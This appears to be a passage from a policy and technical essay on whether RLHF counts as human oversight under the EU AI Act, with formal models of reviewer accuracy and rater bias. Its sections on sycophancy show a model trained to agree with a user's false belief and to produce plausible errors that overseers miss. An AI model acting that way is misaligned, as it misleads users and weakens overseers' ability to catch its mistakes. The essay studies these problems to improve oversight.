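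### Risks that remain after training

Under Article 14(2), the other requirements come before oversight. They include rules on data and accuracy, as well as Article 9, which requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Feedback training that makes the tool more accurate or less discriminatory fits naturally under these requirements.

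Suppose the tool would wrongly place 30 of the 300 applicants near the bottom without feedback training, and 12 with it. The 18 corrected rankings show that the tool's design has improved. Article 14(2) directs oversight "in particular" at risks that persist, so it mainly concerns the remaining 12. A provider who also presents the training as oversight counts the 18 corrections twice and does nothing for the 12 applicants whose files someone still needs to check.

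More feedback of the same kind may not help those 12. If raters consistently undervalue CVs with unfamiliar job titles, training can pass their mistake on to the tool, and more comparisons from the same raters would reinforce it. An officer, however, can phone the Polish-speaking bookkeeper and ask what her last job involved. In a related argument about AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues say that developers can't list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance, so someone has to assess what the agent is doing while it runs.

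This answer is incomplete because of the words "in particular". Overseers may also deal with risks that better design could have removed, so paragraph 2 does not strictly separate the two kinds of work. It does show that lawmakers expected oversight to add something beyond what design could achieve.

### Design-stage oversight before the AI Act

The idea that people can exercise oversight at the design stage has a history in EU policy. In 2019 the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, named three approaches to oversight. Human-in-the-loop meant being able to intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human-on-the-loop meant being able to intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation. Human-in-command meant being able to oversee the system's overall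 activity, including its effects on society, and to decide when and how to use it.

The group defined human-on-the-loop as the capability for "human intervention during the design cycle of the system and monitoring the system's operation". Unlike Baum and Laux's definition, this one expressly includes design. But a provider citing the guidelines could not rely on intervention at the design stage alone, because the definition also requires monitoring.

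The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 gives the provider better support. It lists four possible forms of human oversight and says there may be others. A person might validate an output before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or monitor the system and intervene in real time. The fourth form is oversight "in the design phase, by imposing operational constraints on the AI system", which the White Paper describes without mentioning later monitoring.

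The White Paper's example is a driverless car that must stop operating when visibility is too poor for its sensors, or must keep a certain distance from the vehicle in front. An engineer can state these explicit limits in advance, and an inspector can test them. RLHF makes some outputs more likely than others but does not guarantee that the model will never produce a particular one. A rule that the ranking tool may not reject anyone with a foreign diploma would resemble the car's limits much more than a preference learned from raters would.

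Article 14 does not keep the design-phase form as a separate category, but the preamble still reflects it in part. *Recital 73* calls for systems that people can oversee. It says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and a system that responds to its human operator. The recital therefore treats constraints as part of an arrangement that includes an operator. A learned tendency is hard to describe as a constraint that the system cannot override, because an unusual CV or a cleverly worded application might defeat it.

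Researchers still use the broader sense. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes oversight at design time, run time and inspection time, and focuses on run time because policies and laws increasingly require it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) recognises that people matter at every stage of development, but uses "human oversight" in the narrower sense, for people who oversee a running system. A developer can therefore correctly describe its raters as part of "oversight" in a research paper even if it has done nothing to comply with Article 14.

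### Whether feedback could be anticipatory oversight

Every design choice affects what a system will later do, so without a boundary the anticipatory mode would include all of engineering. Baum and Laux set three conditions. First, the person must act while the provider has the system in operation, and must target a live decision process. Second, the constraints must be meant for a specific setting. Third, and most importantly, the person must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the constraints. If the person can't do this, Baum and Laux call the choice design rather than oversight.

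The original RLHF fails the first two conditions in the payroll example. It took place before the ranking tool existed, and the raters judged answers for every kind of user. It comes slightly closer to meeting the condition on revision, because developers collect new feedback and release new models. But the hospital group doesn't control that process, and the raters don't see how the tool performs at the group.

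Human feedback in training might count as legal oversight under a different arrangement. The software company could review the hospital group's rankings each month, decide which of the officers' corrections were sound, and retrain the group's version of the tool on those. The people who made those decisions would be exercising corrective influence on a live process. They would also need the preparation and capacity that Baum and Laux require of an overseer. An officer who clicks "reject ranking" without knowing that the click will become training data would not be performing that role.

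Baum and Laux have since developed the anticipatory mode with two co-authors in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). The paper imagines an AI secretary that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It declines meetings, each time for a reason that makes sense in that case. Over a week, most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Checking each refusal on its own would miss this pattern, and checking all of them would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

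They propose that the leader write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back. The leader later inspects the pattern of decisions and revises the agenda. In hiring, for example, the head of recruitment might discover over several rounds that the tool favours people with unbroken careers, and add an instruction about parental leave.

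Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology behind such an arrangement, and ordinary RLHF has difficulty with all of them:

- **Articulability.** The system must be able to represent the agenda as reasons, with exceptions and conflicts. Baum and colleagues reject mechanisms that hide the reasons behind an opaque optimisation target, even if they behave correctly case by case. A reward model that turns raters' choices into a score looks like exactly that kind of target.
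- **Inspectability.** People must be able to compare the system's conduct with the agenda, including patterns across many decisions. A record of which answers raters preferred does not explain why the tool ranked an applicant 212th.
- **Modifiability.** Revisions must take effect reliably and soon enough for the next inspection to test them. Baum and colleagues say the cycle cannot work if every revision requires a full retraining run.

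A written constitution or rubric does better on the first requirement, because people can read and dispute it. But a model developer's constitution covers millions of uses, and the hospital group cannot amend it after a bad round of hiring.

Baum and colleagues do give training a role, since they count alignment among the mechanisms that make an agent follow the agenda, along with limits inside the agent's software and safeguards around it. Feedback training may well make a model better at obeying the instruction to refer foreign diplomas. But the oversight consists of a person writing that instruction, checking whether the tool follows it, and changing the instruction when it proves inadequate.

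They also present the anticipatory mode as a complement to live intervention. They argue that it is compatible with Article 14 and assume that the deployer will usually carry it out. They leave open whether providers could share the task by shipping default agendas, and whether a deployer who writes an agenda might become a provider under Article 25 by substantially modifying a high-risk system. Neither possibility would make raters overseers.

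### Laws that reach the people who label

Several laws regulate human feedback, or at least the records a company keeps of it. In the AI Act, these rules are separate from the oversight duty.

According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers of high-risk systems must apply suitable data governance to their training, validation and testing data, including to annotation and labelling. They must state what they assume the data measure, examine the data for bias and, as far as possible, ensure that the data are free of errors. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which plausibly covers raters' recorded preferences. The meaning of "error" is less clear when a rater has chosen between two acceptable CV summaries.

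The article places no conditions on the labellers, such as qualifications, training or a minimum time per item. By contrast, Article 26(2) requires overseers to have competence, training and authority.

Article 10 may not even cover the raters who shaped the underlying model. Under Article 10(6), if a system is developed without training a model, the data rules apply only to its testing data. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank on a hiring system that uses another company's language model without further training. The paper's compliance toolkit has 488 questions for providers, and those on Article 10 concentrate on testing data. They cover how the provider chose its annotators, whether the annotators had relevant expertise, whether they worked inside the organisation, and whether the process included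 a variety of perspectives. These questions are sensible, but the Act does not require particular answers. In the payroll example, they would concern the people who label sample CVs to test the tool.

Providers of high-risk systems must also describe labelling and oversight separately in their technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists labelling procedures in point 2(d), along with the origin of the data and methods of cleaning them, and the assessment of human oversight measures in point 2(e). This separation suggests that lawmakers did not think of labelling as a form of oversight.

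Developers of general-purpose models have had their own documentation duties since August 2025. Under *Annex XI*, they must describe their training methods, their main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, and how they obtained and selected the data. Developers of models with systemic risk, the most capable class, must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning where applicable. These descriptions cover RLHF, but the annex does not mention raters or annotators.

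The software company won't necessarily see any of this, because the Annex XI file goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. The company receives the information in the European Commission's *Annex 12*, which Punzi and colleagues describe as high-level and strictly smaller than the regulators' file. They suggest that providers negotiate for more in their contracts. The Act encourages the AI Office to develop model contract terms, but these had not yet appeared when they wrote.

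The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes slightly further. Companies that sign the voluntary code must document the methods and resources they used to annotate data. This requires disclosure to regulators but sets no standard for the annotators' work. The drafters of the code's safety chapter classified fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as a safety mitigation, not as human oversight.

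China regulates labelling more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 8, a provider that labels data during development must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, assess the quality of the labels and check samples for accuracy. It must also give labellers the necessary training and supervise their work. During an inspection, authorities can require the provider to explain its labelling rules.

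China's cybersecurity standards committee issued more detailed guidance in a technical document in February 2024. Providers should examine labellers before letting them work, assign labelling and reviewing to different people within a task, and allow enough time for each task. At least one reviewer should approve every safety label. A recommended national standard on the security of data labelling followed in November 2025. The Chinese guidance is more explicit about the time labellers need than the AI Act is about the time overseers need.

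These duties serve a different purpose from Article 14. The labelling rules must conform to the Interim Measures as a whole, which also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Training labellers to apply the rules consistently can therefore make a model follow state policy more closely, but it does not give a job applicant, or anyone acting for one, a way to correct a particular result.

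| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires about labelling | What it demands of labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Suitable governance of annotation and labelling | No specific qualifications or working conditions |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | A description of labelling procedures, where relevant | Nothing |
| AI Act, Annex XI | Developers of general-purpose models | A description of training methods and data selection | Nothing; it does not mention labellers |
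| EU code of practice | Model developers that sign it | A description of annotation methods and resources | Nothing beyond that disclosure |
| China's Interim Measures, Article 8 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Clear rules, quality assessment and sample checks | Necessary training, and work under supervision |

### Different systems, different duties

Even on a generous reading of Article 14(3)(a), the article and RLHF would apply to different sets of systems. The article covers systems that lawmakers consider high-risk because of their use, whereas RLHF is used mainly to train language models and other generative systems. Many systems fall into only one of these groups.

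A bank can build a high-risk credit-scoring system from records of who repaid past loans. A face-matching system can learn from pairs of photographs labelled as showing the same person or different people. Neither needs anyone to judge which of two answers is better. The same is true of much hiring software. According to Punzi and colleagues, most research on automated CV screening converts CVs and job descriptions into numerical representations and measures how similar they are, and only a few studies use large language models. Providers of such systems would have no RLHF to offer as an oversight measure, but the systems' overseers have the same duty.

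Most everyday uses of chatbots and writing assistants are not high-risk under the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that screens CVs as high-risk, but finds that agents that write code, draft sales messages or search for documents mainly face transparency duties, unless they are put to a use the Act lists as high-risk, such as judging creditworthiness. The same model, with the same feedback training, could power all of these agents.

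Nannini and colleagues explain this by treating the general-purpose model and the system built on it as separate objects of regulation. The model's developer must provide the documentation described above, while the duties of the system's provider and deployer depend on how people will use the system. RLHF is usually applied to the model, and human oversight to the system. If the hospital group replaced its language-model tool with one that scores how similar CVs are to job descriptions, it might no longer rely on raters' preferences, but it would still have to assign a competent officer once Article 26 applies.

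## What formal models predict about reviewers and raters

A competent officer who reviews a tool's rankings won't necessarily improve them, because the officer can also overturn correct ones. Simple arithmetic shows how good an overseer must be before review raises accuracy, and how a modest bias among raters can become a strong tendency in the trained model. The worked examples use illustrative numbers. Measured detection rates come from experiments on people who review AI recommendations.

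### When review improves accuracy

Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that the overseer catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. Assume that overriding an error always produces the right answer, as it does when there are only two possible outcomes, such as inviting an applicant to interview or not. Review then corrects a share d·e of all cases and spoils a share f·(1−e), so it improves accuracy only if

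d·e > f·(1−e)

Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The officer catches 40% of the errors, which corrects 20 cases, but also wrongly overrides 5% of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 47.5 errors on average. Accuracy falls from 95% to 92.25%, even though the officer reads the files and has full authority.

Correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to 1 here, so even a small f adds many errors. With f at 5%, the officer would have to catch more than 95% of the existing errors to reduce the total. With d at 40%, the officer could overturn at most about 2.1% of the correct recommendations without increasing the total. Overrides reduce errors overall only if more than half of them are right, and in the example fewer than a third are. The override rate is 6.75%, which might be read in a compliance file as a sign of healthy, active oversight.

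Automation bias lowers d. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that overseers who trust the system too little, or themselves too much, have a high f instead.

The condition assumes that every correction succeeds, but an officer may rightly reject a ranking of 212th and then put the applicant in another wrong place. If corrections succeed only with probability c, the left side shrinks to c·d·e. The condition also measures only accuracy, which counts all mistakes as equally bad. If an undetected error does w times as much harm as a wrongful override, review is worthwhile when w·d·e > f·(1−e), which in the example requires w to be above about 2.4. Some weighting fits the purpose of Article 14, which is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A high w is easy to defend for a false biometric match that could put someone in detention, but harder to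 defend in hiring, where either mistake can deny somebody a fair chance at the job.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory explains why d and f tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists use it to model how people decide from noisy evidence whether something is present. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers, who look for errors in a system's output. They separate sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. An officer who overrides at the slightest doubt has a low threshold, so d and f are both high, and raising the threshold lowers both.

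In the simplest version, the strength of the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for errors. Sensitivity is the distance between their centres. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* calculates it by converting the share of real targets a person reports and the false-alarm rate to positions on the standard bell curve (z-values), then subtracting the second from the first. For the officer with d=40% and f=5%, this gives −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.39.

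Suppose the officer keeps the same sensitivity but picks the threshold that makes the final decisions most accurate. On the equal-width curves, that means overriding only when the evidence of an error is overwhelming. The officer then catches about 8% of the errors and overturns about 0.25% of the correct outputs, and accuracy rises to 95.15%. This officer can improve on the tool only slightly, and only by letting 46 of the 50 errors through.

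Few lawmakers would call that effective oversight. To catch many more errors without losing accuracy, the officer needs higher sensitivity, but telling people to be vigilant mostly moves their threshold. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that people must be able to notice relevant cues to monitor successfully, and that poor training, attention or motivation can impair this ability. A screen that hides the CV behind two clicks removes cues, whatever the officer's threshold.

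Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, for which d and f have no definite values until someone chooses a standard of fairness.

### How reviewers respond to a better system

People's thresholds also depend on how often errors occur. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search tasks, such as looking for a tumour in a scan or a weapon in a bag. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised effect of 1.80, which is very large), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. In earlier experiments they cite, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40% or more.

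If officers react to rare errors in the same way, a tool with a lower e will also have a lower d. Three things suggest a smaller effect in an office. The shift was stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which a personnel officer almost never learns. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may indicate publication bias. Finally, reading a CV is a different task from scanning an image.

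Checking less can also be a sensible response to a better system. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how long to check each AI draft. The chance of finding an error rises with checking time, but each extra minute adds less than the last. The reviewer weighs the minutes spent checking against the trouble an undetected error would cause later. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if the reviewer misses it.

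As long as checking is worthwhile at all, a more accurate AI saves time for a reviewer who knows the true error rate, but the same share of drafts goes out with an undetected error. In the example that share is 5/(600−10), or about 0.85% of all drafts. Under Lijo's formula, if the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 3%, the reviewer cuts checking from about 8.9 minutes to 6.3, and the share of errors caught falls from 83% to 72%. The reviewer should stop checking only when the AI errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, and Lijo calculates that establishing this with 95% confidence would take 352 audited drafts without an error.

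In the model, an overconfident reviewer who thinks the AI errs m times less often than it does lets through m times as many errors, provided the reviewer still checks something. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that compared figures in short briefs with company filings. No wrong figure escaped when the reviewer was given the true error rate, but wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs when the rate it was given was ten times too low. This supports the model's logic but is not evidence about people. The constant share also depends on the assumed relation between time and detection, and the model leaves out wrongful overrides, so it describes d but not f.

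Employees also have a reason to check less because they bear the effort of reading, while others bear most of the damage from missed errors. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose reading a file costs the officer effort worth €1 and catches 40% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct final decision. At an error rate of 5%, reading raises the chance of a correct decision by two percentage points, so the bonus must exceed €50 per file to make reading worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, an officer who approves everything is already right 99% of the time and reading adds only 0.4 percentage points, so the bonus must exceed €250.

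The same article suggests that employers might do better with systems whose weaknesses are predictable. If the officer knows that the tool handles foreign diplomas badly, e is high for those files, so reading them carefully is worth the effort.

### What the set-up lets the overseer change

The accuracy condition assumes that an overseer can replace a wrong output with a right one, but some systems don't allow this. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify what human overseers can do using a concept from the theory of computation. They treat the AI as a program that can pause and consult an outside source, called an oracle, which here is a person. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if the person's answer can lead to different final outputs. Stopping the program doesn't count as an output.

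In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries, so the person can only let it finish or stop it. In an endpoint action, it makes one real query and outputs the person's answer. For example, the ranking tool might present five candidates for the officer to choose from. In an involved interaction, the program makes more than one real query, with no fixed limit. The tool might query the officer on whether a gap in employment matters for this post, revise its ranking, and then query the officer on how to treat a foreign diploma.

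These categories correspond to established mathematical concepts (a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction). The correspondence matters because a program that may consult a person repeatedly can solve more problems than one that may consult the same person only once, at the end.

The accuracy condition fits an endpoint action best. Under trivial monitoring, catching an error only removes the output, so someone still has to decide the applicant's case. Under involved interaction, the officer's answers influence what the tool computes next, so the officer affects both e and d, and the officer's contribution is hard to separate from the tool's.

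Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, and want the law to require at least an endpoint action. They read "effective" in Article 14 and "meaningful" in the GDPR guidelines as ruling out trivial monitoring, but complain that neither text specifies what should replace it. They also warn that when person and program influence each other repeatedly, it becomes hard to trace a bad result to either, so a set-up that helps to catch errors may make it harder to hold anyone accountable. They call this trade-off unavoidable, which may be too strong for short exchanges, since a log of three questions could well show which answer moved an applicant down the list.

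The classification shows what a person could change, which may be much more than the person does change. Chiodo and colleagues apply this to the SCHUFA case. The bank seemed to perform an endpoint action, but it considered only the credit score, so a program could have done the same and the set-up was in effect trivial monitoring. They put Uber's self-driving test car, which killed a pedestrian in 2018, in the same category. The operator was looking away from the road, but the car's first warning came only 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly a human reaction time. The operator, but not Uber, faced criminal charges. In the model, d is close to zero for an inattentive overseer, and also for an attentive one who depends on a warning that comes too late.

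### From raters' choices to a trained model

Raters affect individual decisions only through the scores that a reward model learns from them. Developers commonly assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(y) is the score of output y, the probability that a rater prefers output y₁ to output y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

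The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores mean an even split, and a 60% preference implies a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring outputs without moving too far from where it began. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the standard objective. With π for the model under training and π0 for the starting model, the aim is to maximise

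average of r(y) − β·KL(π‖π0)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and is zero if nothing has changed. The number β controls the strength of the penalty for drifting. Developers include the penalty because the score is "at best a proxy objective" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and a model that is optimized too strongly for a proxy can earn high scores with poor answers.

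This objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in the form

π*(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The trained model multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results so they add up to one. With only two possible outputs, each unit of probability shifted to the better-scoring one raises the average score by the difference in scores. It also raises the penalty for departing from the starting model by β times the amount the log-odds have already moved. Shifting more probability stops helping when these two rates are equal, so training raises the log-odds of the better-scoring output by the score difference divided by β.

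Suppose the model can summarise a CV in two ways. One summary is correct. The other is plausible but counts overlapping jobs twice, so it credits the applicant with five years' experience instead of three. Raters don't have time to add up the dates, and 60% prefer the wrong summary. The starting model produces each summary half the time, and β is 0.1. ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1 is about 4.055, and exp(4.055) is about 57.7. After training, the wrong summary is therefore 57.7 times as likely as the correct one, and the model produces it about 98% of the time.

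The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. With β=1, the model would produce the wrong summary 60% of the time, matching the raters, and with β=0.5 about 69% of the time. The result also depends on how often the model made this mistake before training. If that was 1% of the time, the same training at β=0.1 would raise the figure to about 37%.

Amplification also helps when most raters are right. If 60% of them preferred the correct summary, the trained model would produce it 98% of the time and would be far more reliable than a typical rater. So RLHF can work well despite a lot of random error among raters, but it amplifies mistakes that most of them share.

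A better reward model wouldn't solve this, because in the example the reward model already represents the raters perfectly. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about minority opinions. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and there is no penalty for drifting, the optimal model gives that answer every time. They call the extreme case "preference collapse" and propose a different penalty, which rewards variety so that the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. In tests on two fairly small language models, the new penalty reduced their measure of mismatch by 29% and 41%. For the CV summary, however, the model would still give the wrong answer 60% of the time, down from 98%, so matching raters' preferences suits questions of taste better than questions of fact.

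The Bradley–Terry model also simplifies raters by giving every output a single score, so it can't represent circular preferences, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) treats this as a reason to look for other methods. The usual analysis assumes that raters have stable preferences and that other variation in their ratings is noise that averages out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that noise doesn't average out if stressful working conditions push many raters in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured such an effect.

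### How RLHF can amplify sycophancy

Some shared mistakes come from sycophancy, the model's tendency to agree with its user. Suppose the officer types, "This applicant left her last job after three months, so she must be unreliable," when the CV shows that the job was a three-month contract. A sycophantic model would agree that she is unreliable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes such answers more common.

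Their main result is that, when a prompt contains a false belief, training increases agreement with it if and only if agreement has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers. This means that answers that agree have a higher average exp(r/β) than answers that correct the user. A few very high-scoring agreeing answers can be enough, because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest scores. When training is light (a large β), agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

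Shapira and colleagues then relate the average scores to raters' preferences. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. They average these log-odds, weighting each pair by how likely the starting model is to produce it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers have the higher average score exactly when this weighted average is positive. It may not be positive even if raters favour the agreeing answer in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for the correcting answer can outweigh many slight preferences for the agreeing one.

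The same raters' choices can make a model less sycophantic or much more so, depending on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the starting model corrects the officer half the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of ten equally likely agreeing answers. Raters prefer nine of these to the correction 55% of the time. The tenth is absurd, and 95% of raters prefer the correction. The log-odds of raters preferring an agreeing answer to the correction average about −0.11 across the ten, so light training makes the model slightly less sycophantic. Stronger training, at β=0.1, almost eliminates the absurd answer and strongly favours the other nine, raising agreement from 50% to about 87%.

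Shapira and colleagues derive these results for an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to learn from them fully, and training that reaches the exact optimum. They also show that the conclusion about average scores holds under some mismatch between the Bradley–Terry model and the raters, provided the raters' bias is large enough. Real training is approximate and could drift in ways the theory doesn't predict.

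They also checked how often real reward models favour agreement. The questions were mostly factual, with a mistaken belief attached. For each one, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the theory predicts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of samples made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Amplification is therefore a serious risk on a large minority of questions.

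Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is β·ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative, where m₁ and m₀ are the starting model's average values of exp(r/β) for answers that agree with the belief and answers that correct it. They prove that the corrected model is the closest to the ordinary RLHF result, in KL divergence, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting model. If the wrong CV summary were an answer that agreed with the officer, the penalty would be 0.405, which would exactly cancel the score difference and return the model to an even split.

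The correction therefore guarantees only that training won't add sycophancy, and it leaves whatever the starting model already had. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may hold the false belief expressed in it. If they are right, using separate raters would be a simple precaution.

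### How training changes the overseer's task

A plausible error can fool a rater during training and an overseer later. Training on approval discourages the mistakes that raters notice, so the mistakes that remain are more likely to be ones that raters overlook. An officer with similar knowledge and just as little time may overlook them too. Training may therefore lower both the error rate and the share of errors that the officer catches. If e′ and d′ are the rates after training, undetected errors become rarer only if

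e′(1−d′) < e(1−d)

Take the officer from the first example and suppose that training halves the share of errors caught, from 40% to 20%. The outcome depends on how far the error rate falls:

| Out of 1,000 cases (illustrative) | Before training | After training, e′=3% | After training, e′=4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Undetected errors | 30 (3.0%) | 24 (2.4%) | 32 (3.2%) |
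| Correct outputs wrongly overridden, f=5% | 47.5 | 48.5 | 48 |
| Accuracy after review | 92.25% | 92.75% | 92% |

The break-even error rate is 3.75%. A provider could truthfully advertise that its new tool makes a fifth fewer errors than its predecessor, 4% instead of 5%, and the hospital group that bought it would still end up with more undetected errors.

However, d can fall even when fewer errors go undetected. Suppose that 25 of the original 50 errors are obvious and the officer catches 70% of them, while the other 25 are plausible and the officer catches 10%. Overall, the officer catches 20 of the 50, or 40%. If training removes 20 of the obvious errors, 5 obvious and 25 plausible ones remain, and the officer catches 6 of the 30, or 20%. The detection rate has halved although the officer is no worse at catching either kind, and undetected errors have fallen from 30 to 24.

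Removing errors cannot by itself increase the number that escape detection. That number rises only if training creates new plausible errors, makes existing errors harder to spot, or makes the officer less watchful. With 40 errors, for example, d′ would be about 20% if 7 were obvious and 33 plausible, eight more plausible errors than before training. The question is therefore whether training on approval only leaves convincing errors behind or also produces more of them. The RLHF example shows that it can produce more, since the wrong CV summary went from half of all summaries to nearly all of them. How often this happens has to be measured in experiments on people who rate and label.

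In Lijo's model, reduced watchfulness could have the same effect. A reviewer who knows the true error rate cuts back on checking just enough to keep undetected errors at 0.85%. But suppose training lowers the tool's error rate from 5% to 3% and also makes its explanations so fluent that the reviewer believes the rate is 1%. On Lijo's formula, undetected errors would roughly triple, to about 2.5%.

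Greater trust would probably also reduce wrongful overrides. If f falls from 5% to 1% in the table's last column, accuracy after review is about 95.8%, well above the original 92.25%, even though undetected errors have still risen from 30 to 32. An employer who wants the best shortlist overall would welcome the change, but a regulator who gives much more weight to undetected errors might not. The officer still makes the result slightly less accurate, because the tool alone would be right 96% of the time.

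The combined condition applies most directly to models whose rewards come from human approval. An automatic check can reduce plausible errors too if it supplies part of the reward and can find mistakes that raters miss, such as years of experience that don't match the dates on a CV. In that case, e could fall with little or no loss in d.

An average error rate also doesn't show whom the errors affect. If most of the 24 undetected errors fall on applicants with foreign diplomas, the drop from 30 may not have helped them. The number of errors can also rise while the rate falls, if there are more applications. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps people develop products faster. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. The same could happen to the hospital group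 if a faster tool led it to process 3,000 applications instead of 1,000. Even in the favourable case, where undetected errors fall from 3.0% to 2.4%, their number would rise from 30 to 72.

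## Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

In controlled experiments, researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can measure the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch (d) and the share of correct ones that they override (f). Researchers can also randomly assign who sees a recommendation and compare the groups to measure its effect.

In most of these experiments, people decide better with an AI recommendation than without one. They often still do worse than the AI alone, and they miss many of its errors, including some they would have avoided without its help.

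### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare results across tasks, they expressed differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

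The first figure is useful to an employer who wants to help a personnel officer decide. A lawmaker who wants the officer to catch the tool's errors needs to know how the officer and the tool together compare with the tool alone. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

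One of the pooled papers found both patterns with a single experimental design. The AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. The AI was wrong about 27% of the birds and people with its advice were wrong about 10%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. The people judging hotel reviews overruled more of the AI's correct answers than its wrong ones.

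Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the overseers Article 14 requires will become more likely to lower accuracy as providers improve their tools, because more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews.

Results also depended on the type of task. People and AI together made worse decisions than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). They did slightly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but that difference could be due to chance (g = 0.19). The oversight that laws require usually involves decisions. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, although a provider might well offer such features as oversight measures.

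These averages combine very different experiments with AI systems that are now old. Still, in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the personnel officer does.

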